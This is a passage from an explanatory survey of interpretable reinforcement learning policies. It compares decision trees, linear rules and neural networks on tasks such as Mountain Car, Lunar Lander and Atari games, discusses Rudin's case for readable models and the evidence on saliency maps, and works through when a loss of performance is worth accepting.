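The policy then takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the hill, at *x* = −0.5, a car moving right at 0.02 gets scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. The nine numbers mostly amount to "push the way the car is already moving", but a reader has to do some arithmetic to see this.

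Trees looked more readable than networks when the researchers measured time, because each decision uses only one path through the tree. When they measured program size, some networks looked more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters.

### Lunar Lander, Pong and Seaquest

For each task, Kohler and colleagues ran the highest-scoring policy of each kind on 100 new episodes, to avoid favoring policies that had scored well by luck. The kind that best balanced return and readability varied by task. It was a small network in Lunar Lander, which has eight inputs, and a tree in Pong, which has 20. In Lunar Lander, policies could also become simpler up to a point without losing reward.

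The more complex copies failed to solve Pong, and the researchers conclude that the game requires a minimum level of interpretability. They suggest that simplicity can prevent overfitting. But they count an Atari game as solved when a policy reaches the lower of the original network's score and a human's, so the original network also solves Pong, though it is far more complex than any copy. Complexity alone therefore can't explain the failures, and the result applies only to the policies these copying methods produced.

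None of the copies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs. Some fairly simple policies did solve HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs, but the study counts a return of 3,000 as a solution. In Ringer and Tokic's tree-pruning experiments, the HalfCheetah expert scored 8,898 and the tree copied from it scored 5,023. That tree would count as a solution even though its return is 44% lower than the expert's.

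The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict the two readability measures from features of the task. The number of inputs accounted for 81% of the model's predictive importance for decision time and 36% for program size, while the number of actions accounted for 2% or less. The number of inputs matters partly because a linear rule needs a weight for every combination of input and action, which comes to 6 weights for Mountain Car, 120 for Pong and 3,240 for Seaquest. The percentages are rough because there were only 16 tasks.

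### Program length and human understanding

Kohler and colleagues did not ask people to read the policies in their study. They argue that their measures are valid because they lead to the same conclusions as earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built on equations. They also found that networks with longer programs took much longer to verify. Verification here means using a computer to prove that a network never takes a given action in a given range of situations. This result supports using the measures to estimate how much work a computer must do to check a policy.

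A person reading such a program does different work from a computer running it. The computer multiplies 30.830 by 0.02 about as easily as it compares two numbers, but most people would find the comparison far easier. The measures also leave out what the inputs mean. If a programmer renamed "vertical speed" to "x7" throughout a policy, its decision time would not change, but readers would no longer know what that input meant. In the apartment-price experiments described earlier, even people who could predict a short formula's output well were often bad at noticing its mistakes.

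Reading a policy may also mean following it through a whole episode. The researchers repeated their comparison using the total decision time for each episode and found the same trade-offs. But they point out that the length of an episode can depend on the policy. By this measure, a policy that takes more steps to finish looks harder to read than a faster one with an equally long rule.

The two measures are most convincing when used to compare a small tree with a larger one on the same inputs. They are weaker evidence that a network is easier to understand than a tree, because that depends on how people handle different kinds of calculation.

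### An optimal tree for a maze

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that a tree of limited depth loses no performance on one family of problems. In these problems, an agent moves one step at a time towards a goal, around *k* rectangular obstacles whose sides line up with the axes. In two dimensions it can move up, down, left or right. The same definition works in *d* dimensions with boxes instead of rectangles. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the best policy takes a shortest route.

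Some optimal policy is provably a decision tree whose depth is at most a constant multiple of log *k* + 2<sup>*d*</sup>, where *k* is the number of obstacles and *d* is the number of dimensions. The tree is oblique, meaning that its questions can test weighted sums of the coordinates. In two or three dimensions, doubling the number of obstacles adds only a few questions to each path through the tree.

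The proof reduces an infinite maze to a finite number of points. In two dimensions, it extends every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole plane and draws a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. These lines divide the plane into cells, each either entirely inside an obstacle or entirely free. The agent can walk from any point in a free cell to any of the cell's corners without hitting anything.

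The central step is to show that some shortest route always leaves a cell through a corner. The agent moves only along the axes, so three steps right and two steps up make a route of length five in any order. Reordering the steps can therefore redirect a shortest route through corners without making it longer. A standard route-finding algorithm can then compute the distance from every corner to the goal.

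The tree first finds the agent's cell by binary search, with each question halving the possible range of one coordinate. It then compares the total distance to the goal through each corner of the cell. A cell has four corners in two dimensions and 2<sup>*d*</sup> in *d* dimensions, which gives the second term in the depth.

In the paper's example, the goal is at (0, 0) and the agent starts at (2, −2). One obstacle covers *x* from 3 to 6 and *y* from −1 to 1, and the other covers *x* from 1 to 3 and *y* from −6 to −3. The agent's cell has corners at (1, −1), (3, −1), (1, −3) and (3, −3). Each corner is two steps from the agent, and the total distances to the goal through them are 4, 6, 6 and 8, so the agent heads for (1, −1). Anywhere in this cell, the route through (1, −1) is at least as short as the one through (3, −3) if *x* − *y* ≤ 6. The tree can test this condition because *x* − *y*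 is a weighted sum of the coordinates.

Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues call these trees interpretable without showing that people can read them. In a flat maze, the individual questions seem reasonable, because each weighted sum compares the lengths of two routes, but the size of the whole tree is a bigger problem. With ten obstacles there can be 21 lines in each direction, which divide each axis into 43 pieces, counting the lines themselves. A path through the tree then needs at most 15 questions, 12 to find the agent's place and three to compare corners, but the whole tree has to cover up to 1,849 (43²) places.

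More dimensions make even a single path long. Mansour and colleagues suggest that drug dosing can resemble a maze, with unsafe doses as obstacles. If each of ten drugs were a dimension, a cell would have 1,024 corners to compare. The theorem covers an agent that sometimes fails to move, as long as this is equally likely everywhere, but not one that slips in the wrong direction, like the robot in the corridor of four squares.

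### When actions are continuous

Many robots have to choose both the direction and the strength of a push. An ordinary decision tree stores one fixed action at the end of each path, so a tree with eight endings can apply at most eight different forces. More precise control requires a larger tree.

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed actions with formulas. It starts from a trained network and uses oblique questions to divide the possible states into regions. In each region, it approximates the network's actions with a weighted sum of the inputs. It then drops weights that make little difference and merges neighbouring regions if one formula fits both.

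For Mountain Car, for example, the method produces two rules that set the force from position *x* and velocity *v*, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In one region the force is 0.8*x* + 0.4, which is always positive, so the car pushes right. In the other it is 0.6*x* − 0.5*v* − 0.9, which is always negative, so the car pushes left. Within each region, the formula only adjusts how hard the car pushes. These two rules performed as well as the original network.

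The table shows how much of the expert's return simple policies kept on tasks with continuous actions. Ringer and Tokic allowed their trees up to 1,024 leaves, the points where a path ends in an action. The last column gives the size of the ORCAID rules, roughly the number of weights and conditions in them.

| Task | Inputs | Actions | Tree, Ringer and Tokic | Tree, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | ORCAID rules | Size of ORCAID rules |
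|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 | 1 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 24 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 100% | 95% | 90% | 62 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 2 | 90% | 39% | 90% | 316 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | – | 17% | 89% | 720 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 56% | 47% | 78% | 3,215 |
| Walker | 17 | 6 | 46% | – | – | – |

Trees lose little of the return on tasks with few inputs and actions, but about half of it on the largest tasks. Inputs and actions increase together in this table, so we can't separate their effects. Precision also matters, even with a single action. In a task where a cart has to balance two linked poles, ordinary trees kept 5% of the return, while the ORCAID rules kept all of it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say the trees failed because small errors in the force have a large effect on the poles.

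On Lunar Lander, the trees kept 90% of the return in one study and 39% in the other. The studies used different experts and collected data differently, so the larger loss can't be an unavoidable result of using a tree. Weak trees also make any method compared with them look better.

The ORCAID paper reports results for Mountain Car at several model sizes. A tree of size 16 kept 27% of the return, and an ORCAID model of size 18 kept 91%. However, the size formula counts every input at every leaf of an ordinary tree, even inputs that the path to that leaf doesn't test. The tree of size 16 has only three questions and four actions, and many people would find it easier to read than weighted sums.

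Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models score the policies on 15 questions about how understandable they were. Their scores favored the ORCAID rules over ordinary trees on seven of nine tasks. On the other two, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the models split evenly, and the trees had slightly higher average scores. The study did not test whether human readers would agree. The 3,215 weights and conditions for HalfCheetah are probably too many for most people to read, and that policy still loses 22% of the return.

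The rules helped the researchers find faults in the original networks. The swimming robot in Swimmer is symmetric, so a rule that works when it bends one way should also work, mirrored, when it bends the other way. When the researchers let mirrored rules override the network in the matching situations, the return rose in 61% of their tests, by up to 4.2%.

### Formulas for different regions

*Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) also uses a separate linear formula for each region, but defines the regions by reference points. The policy applies the formula of the reference point closest to the current state. During training, the method adds a point wherever the current formula copies the network badly and removes any whose formula is almost the same as a neighbour's.

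For Mountain Car, the best policy had 32 regions. Over all runs, the copies averaged a return of 93.53, compared with 93.48 for the network. Deproost and colleagues describe the copies' median return as higher, but their table lists the same median for both. A few copies did much worse than the network ever did, with returns as low as 71.

The second task was to cross a square to a goal while avoiding a pit in the middle. The best policy had 13 regions, and the average return fell from 16.6 for the network to 12.7 for the copies. The copies' typical return was only slightly lower than the network's, but about 13% of their runs did far worse, with an average return of −8. Falling into the pit subtracts 10 points, and the researchers found that the copied policy failed to avoid it from several important positions. The average loss of four points therefore describes the risk poorly, because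 the policy usually works well but sometimes falls into the pit.

Each formula in these policies is short, but it is harder to tell where each one applies. A reader has to calculate the distance to every reference point to be sure which one is closest. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest defining the regions along the axes in future, as an ordinary tree does. Both of their tasks have only two inputs, so they could draw the regions on a page, which would be impossible with 17 inputs.

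### Pruning a tree that is already trained

A tree grown to copy a network can contain branches that the policy hardly needs. Ringer and Tokic tested three ways to remove them. One limits the tree's depth, and another removes questions where nearly all the examples have the same action. The third, which performed best on most tasks, counts how often the policy visits each part of the tree and tries to remove the least visited parts.

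A rarely used branch can still be essential, for example if it controls the last moment before landing. The third method therefore reruns the policy after each cut and restores the branches if the return has fallen too far. To save time, it tests cuts in batches and halves any batch that fails.

For the continuous version of Lunar Lander, the original tree had 1,024 leaves and an average return of 236.5. The return did not fall steadily as the tree shrank:

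| Leaves | Average return | Share of the expert's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 64% |

The tree with 32 leaves is about 3% of the original size and still scores above 200, the usual standard for solving this task. But returns varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of roughly 90 to 165, so some of the differences in score between trees are probably due to chance. Someone who picks the best-scoring tree should test it again on new episodes.

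In most tasks, pruning did not lower the return much at first, but the return dropped sharply once the tree became too small. In Cart-Pole, the method could cut a tree from eight leaves to six without lowering the return. In Acrobot, pruning sometimes raised the return, perhaps because it removed branches that had fitted noise in the training data. Ringer and Tokic measured readability only by the number of leaves, but note that people may find a larger tree easier to read if its inputs are more meaningful.

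### Better weights for a linear rule

A linear rule can perform badly because its form is too simple, or because limited data gave it the wrong weights. Better fitting can correct the weights without making the rule any longer. Yi, Lin and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning*, for businesses and hospitals that have records of past decisions but can't freely experiment with new ones.

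Yi and colleagues estimate the value of each action as a weighted sum. They work backwards from the last decision to the first, fitting the weights at each stage with a form of least squares. Ordinary least squares is unreliable when the inputs barely vary in some direction, because it divides by the variance, so a variance of 0.01 multiplies errors by 100. Ridge regression adds a constant to the variance first, and a constant of 0.1 reduces the factor to about 9. Yi and colleagues use a broader family of such corrections, called spectral filters, and choose the strength automatically from the data.

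They report that the method matched or outperformed the alternatives in simulations and on data from the video platform Kuaishou and the shopping site Taobao. They still consider the trade-off real, because a weighted sum can't represent every pattern in a complicated problem.

These rules can also become long, because the method gives each stage its own weights and the inputs at each stage include all earlier observations and actions. With five measurements and one action per stage, ten stages need 330 weights. The best action can depend on the measurements only if the inputs also include combinations of measurements and actions, which require more weights.

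### Named quantities and features of an image

Simple policies for video games need the screen reduced to a manageable number of inputs. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) used a neural network to compress each group of screen images into 16 numbers, then trained simple policies on those numbers to copy the agent. They tested two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, and Lunar Lander, where the eight inputs are named quantities such as height and vertical speed.

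They compared decision trees with two kinds of linear rule. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Linear regression computes a single weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest action number. The table gives each copy's return as a percentage of the original agent's return, and names the algorithm that trained the original agent.

| Task and agent | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
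|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

Linear rules can work well even where linear regression fails. In Lunar Lander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. Linear regression treats these numbers as quantities, so a prediction halfway between left and right fires the main engine, which makes no sense. Logistic regression also uses only weighted sums but avoids this problem, and it often did well.

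A simpler policy can also earn a high percentage of the agent's return because the agent is weak. In Lunar Lander, the logistic copy of the DQN agent earned almost twice the agent's return, but that doesn't show how it compares with a good policy. Copying a mediocre agent more closely isn't necessarily an advantage. The tree agreed with the agent on 78% of states, compared with 73% for the logistic copy, but earned less than a quarter of the logistic copy's return.

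The trees in the paper's diagrams have at most three questions on a path, but the researchers measured the returns on the full trees, before shortening them. The results therefore don't show how well an agent would play with the shortened trees.

Qian and colleagues also ran a study in which 50 people used a MsPacman tree to work out the agent's action in four situations and then rated their trust in it. They chart the answers, response times and ratings but don't report an overall accuracy. The participants saw only one kind of policy, so the study can't show that a tree is easier to follow than the alternatives.

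The questions also don't fit the tree in the same paper. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the example path through the tree tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds of about 20 or less. The questions do fit a tree in an earlier version of the method, which Qian and Zhao (2026) trained on a much smaller set of selected states (*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*). The people in the study may therefore have read a different policy from the one whose returns the paper reports.

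Answering one question about the earlier tree requires checking that 6,892.5 is below 14,173.3, that 765.0 is below 2,304.7 and that 6,187.5 is below 6,694.6. The answer is action 7. Anyone can make these comparisons, but they don't explain why the agent chose that action, because none of the three features has a known meaning. The Lunar Lander tree, by contrast, first checks vertical speed, and a reader can see why that matters for landing.

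Using image features thus hardly lowered the trees' returns in these games, but it made the rules much less informative. A neural network still processes the screen, and it probably does much of the work of identifying ghosts and pellets before the tree chooses an action. Kohler and colleagues instead gave their Atari policies lists of objects, so every input keeps its meaning. But Seaquest then has 180 inputs, and none of their simple policies could solve it.

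## When the loss in performance is worth accepting

If a readable policy performs worse than a neural network, designers should first check whether the loss in performance is necessary. A better search might find a policy that is just as easy to read and performs better.

### The trade-off curve

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good in both return and readability and better in at least one. Policies that no alternative dominates form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front. On this curve, improving either return or readability means reducing the other. If a policy is off the curve, designers can improve one without reducing the other, and often they can improve both.

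*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a search on the AutoTaxi benchmark that produced a decision tree with a correctness of 0.916 and an explainability score of 14. A second search near that tree found another with the same explainability score and a correctness of 0.918. The second tree dominates the first, so there is no reason to keep the first. Ringer and Tokic's 32-leaf tree for Lunar Lander also dominates their 116-leaf one when performance is measured by average return.

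Many methods look for the curve by maximising performance minus a penalty for complexity. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) notes that this weighted sum can miss part of the curve. Suppose three trees with 3, 12 and 30 questions have returns of 60, 70 and 100, and no other tree dominates them. With a penalty of λ per question, their scores are 60 − 3λ, 70 − 12λ and 100 − 30λ. The middle tree beats the smallest only if λ is below 1.11, and it beats the largest only if λ is above 1.67, so no penalty selects it. A designer can still find it by maximising return with a limit of 12 questions.

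Development time also matters. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) treats it as a third dimension alongside performance and explainability. With more time, a team may find a model that improves on its previous best in both, so a trade-off that exists after a week of work may disappear after a year.

### Rudin's case for readable models

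Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models for decisions such as bail and medical treatment. A separate explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any explanation that can't replace it must be wrong somewhere. People who rely on such an explanation have to troubleshoot both the explanation and the black box.

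An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using different inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the approximation could use race even if COMPAS did not.

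COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, which people type in. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. With two inputs, about 2% do. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is about as accurate as COMPAS. This smaller model is easier to read and less exposed to typing errors.

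A project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid illustrates her argument that people can improve a model they understand. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but the team improved performance by much more when they interpreted the results, corrected the data and trained again. Comparisons on a fixed dataset don't measure this improvement.

These examples are about predictions, and the evidence for Rudin's view is strongest for tabular data with meaningful inputs. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, also found no strict trade-off for such data. However, Rudin and colleagues think a readable model is probably unnecessary for advertising, or where a person can check and correct each result.

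### Many near-optimal models

Rudin also argues that a problem often has many models that perform almost equally well, and that some of them are likely to be simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. They call the set of near-optimal models the Rashomon set, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. If $\hat L(f)$ is a model's error on the training data and $\hat f$ is the best model in a class $\mathcal F$, the set is

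$$\{f \in \mathcal F : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta\}$$

where θ is the extra error that the designer will tolerate.

Suppose 1% of all models in a class are near-optimal, and the class contains 500 simple models. If the simple models were a random sample, the chance that at least one is near-optimal would be 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or 99.3%. If only one model in a million were near-optimal, the chance would be 0.05%. The argument therefore depends on what share of models are near-optimal and on whether simple models are as likely as others to be among them.

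Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. They also prove a version of their result that instead requires every complex model to have a simple one close to it, and the error to change smoothly from one model to the next. Designers can't directly check whether a simple model will be near-optimal on new data, but they can check whether several standard algorithms perform about equally well on the problem. The researchers suggest that if they do, the near-optimal set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

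For policies, the corresponding set contains every policy whose return is within θ of the best. In the four-cell grid, an agent that sees both coordinates has 4⁴, or 256, deterministic memoryless policies, eight of which are optimal. Decision trees with at most one question can express 28 of the 256, including two of the optimal ones. A random sample of 28 policies would have about a 61% chance of including at least one optimal policy.

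Nobody can count the policies for a walking robot in this way. The results from supervised learning also don't apply directly, because a policy can copy nearly all of an expert's actions and still lose most of the return, as in the corridor example of Bastani and colleagues.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) study a narrower set of policies, those that behave identically but differ internally. They trained several neural networks on the same expert actions, starting from different random weights. A model checker then built the full set of states and transitions that each network could produce. Some networks behaved identically but differed in how important each input was, as in the earlier air-compressor example. All of these policies were neural networks, so the result doesn't show that a simple policy exists.

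### Keeping the stronger policy

Crook and colleagues accept much of Rudin's criticism but find the argument about near-optimal models weak. They see no independent reason to expect the set of such models to be large in every field, or to expect a large set to contain a simple model. Even if a good readable model exists, finding it may take too long, since finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard.

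They also argue that some tasks depend on patterns too complex for a simple model. Decades of work on hand-designed features did not match deep learning at recognising images or processing language. Requiring a readable policy for such a task can lower performance, which can also cause harm. A readable insulin policy that keeps blood sugar in the safe range less often than a less readable one would harm patients even if it had no hidden fault.

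They propose keeping the stronger model and putting as much effort into explaining it as a team would otherwise spend on designing a readable one. Even an incomplete explanation can reveal a fault, such as an image classifier's reliance on something irrelevant. They think the risks should determine how much weight performance and explainability each get. They suggest that explainability may matter most in court and performance in medicine, whereas Rudin wants readable models in both.

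*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman et al., 2025) applies this approach to reinforcement learning. It trains two networks to estimate the future reward and risk of a fixed policy's actions, then adds these estimates to a graph of the policy like the ones CAPS produces. Developers use the graph to find risky states and attack the policy there. In one test, attacks on half the steps reduced an agent's safety by about 72%. The researchers then made the agent much safer by adding a safety shield and a separate safe policy, without retraining the original policy.

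The method found a real weakness, but the risk estimates in its explanatory graphs were off by up to about a third. In the user studies, people understood policies about as well with the new graphs as with those of CAPS, so the risk estimates did not clearly improve understanding. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) calls explainability an open challenge for language models trained by reinforcement learning.

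### Do saliency maps explain agents?

Saliency maps, like the importance maps for the Pong agents, are a common way to explain an agent post hoc. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on such maps. The researchers proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour in 40 of these claims, but supported only three of the 46 with further experiments.

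Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the game. One was that a Breakout agent aims for tunnels in the wall of bricks. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright area on the saliency map with it. Instead, the saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. This undermines using the map to infer that the agent aims for tunnels, but it may still aim at some, because the test didn't measure where it aimed.

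In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the saliency on the score hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but did not show how the agent used it. Enemies were also often salient, but moving them closer to the agent did not make them more salient.

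*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) later tested the maps more systematically, comparing five methods on four games. The researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the maps changed. Most did, as they should, but those from one method, Noise Sensitivity, barely responded to changes in the final layer. The researchers fixed this by measuring only the effect on the chosen action.

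They also covered the whole image and uncovered the supposedly important pixels first. If a map is accurate, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. No method did well in every version of this test. When noise covered the image, random maps beat all five methods at identifying what favoured the chosen action in two games. Changing the settings improved two of the methods, but the new settings did badly when the image was covered in black. These results support Crook and colleagues' view that researchers can measure fidelity and sometimes improve it. However, the results don't identify a single method that users can rely on.

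Even a fairly accurate map may not help people. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them which goal each agent had.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
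|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing at random | 25% |

The saliency maps came from SARFA, the method that had done best at explaining chosen actions in one version of Huber and colleagues' test. For each of the four goals, the most common answer participants gave with these maps was wrong, and participants were often overconfident. The study did not include readable policies, and people might also struggle to infer an agent's goal from a small decision tree.

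Other post hoc methods have done better at revealing faults. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, describe a 2021 study by Olson and others of a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship's position. After non-experts viewed slightly altered game screens on which the agent would act differently, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%.

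### What a fault would have to cost

A hypothetical calculation shows what designers need to know to choose between the two approaches. Suppose a readable policy loses 2 units of return per episode and will run for 1,000 episodes, for a total loss of 2,000 units. It also lowers the chance that the system goes into use with an undetected fault from 5% to 1%. If such a fault would cost *C* units, the readable policy is worth using when

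$$(0.05 - 0.01)\,C > 2 \times 1{,}000, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C > 50{,}000$$

The result depends heavily on what else the designers could do. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Total return lost | Reduction in chance of undetected fault | Fault must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2,000 | 4 percentage points | 50,000 |
| Ten times as many episodes | 20,000 | 4 points | 500,000 |
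| A post hoc method already lowers the chance to 2% | 2,000 | 1 point | 200,000 |
| The readable policy performs equally well | 0 | 4 points | 0 |

The third row compares a readable policy with a stronger one that people have tried to explain, which is the comparison Crook and colleagues ask for. If the explanation also lowers the chance to 1%, finding faults doesn't justify any loss of return. Over more episodes, the fault may also do more harm, for example if it causes an accident every thousand episodes, so the threshold in the second row can be too high.

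The chance of an undetected fault is the chance that a fault exists multiplied by the chance that people miss it. In the example, the 5% could come from a 10% chance of a fault and a 50% chance of a miss. Readability would then have to lower the chance of a miss from 50% to 10%. It might not lower that chance at all, since people in the apartment-price experiments were often no better at spotting errors when they could see the model's weights.

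Researchers usually measure lost return, but they rarely measure how often people miss faults. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) reports that researchers working on explainable agents routinely leave out human tests, and that those who run them often ask only about confidence or understanding. Published experiments also make it hard to find the chance that a fault exists and the harm it would do, measured in the same units as the return.

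Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark that would measure part of what is missing. A coding agent would try to repair a broken reinforcement learning agent with the help of an explanation method. The score would be the repaired agent's performance. Planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. The coding agent would also attempt the repairs without an explanation method, to show how much each method adds. The researchers have not yet run the benchmark, and results from a coding agent may not apply to human engineers.

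### Buildings, clinics and spacecraft

In process control, a simple policy can be worth having because a computer can check it. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) describes a decision tree that controls a building's heating and cooling. Every path through the tree applies to a definite range of inputs and ends in a temperature setting. Suppose a requirement forbids strong heating when a room is warm. The checking program finds the paths that can apply to a warm room and checks the setting at the end of each. If a setting breaks the requirement, the designers change only that setting.

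This method guarantees two of the paper's three requirements for every possible input but checks the third only statistically. It catches every fault that those two requirements describe, even if the tree is too large for a person to read, though people still have to write the right requirements.

In medicine, a comparison of readable and opaque models needs results for the difficult cases. Rudin and colleagues cite an example from in vitro fertilisation in which many obvious cases inflated a black box's reported accuracy. Obvious cases raise the scores of both kinds of model and can hide a difference between them that matters to patients.

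A readable model can also help even when it has no faults. Rudin points out that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. A doctor who can see that an insulin rule ignores exercise can adjust the dose for a patient who has just been running. The break-even calculation leaves out this benefit, so it can set the threshold too high.

The spacecraft programme that Hobbs and colleagues describe uses neural networks, but a separate program checks each action against 14 safety constraints on matters such as motion, power and temperature, and changes any action that would break one. A human operator can also override the network. These safeguards reduce the expected harm from a fault without making the policy readable, so there is less reason to give up performance for a readable policy. They can't catch a fault that breaks no constraint,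 such as leaving part of the other craft uninspected.

The safeguards can also affect what the network learns. Hobbs and colleagues found that agents trained with the checking program came to depend on it in risky situations unless they lost reward each time it intervened. The team also worked with researchers at Stanford to prove properties of a docking network directly. They distinguish proofs that something bad will never happen from proofs that something good eventually will, because a spacecraft that never moves may avoid every collision without ever docking.

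Return may not account for the weight a sensor adds or the chance that it fails, and both favour a policy that needs fewer sensors. But in Hamilton and colleagues' inspection task, agents without optional sensors used much more fuel than agents with the best-scoring pair, so leaving out those two sensors would save money only if they cost more than the extra fuel.
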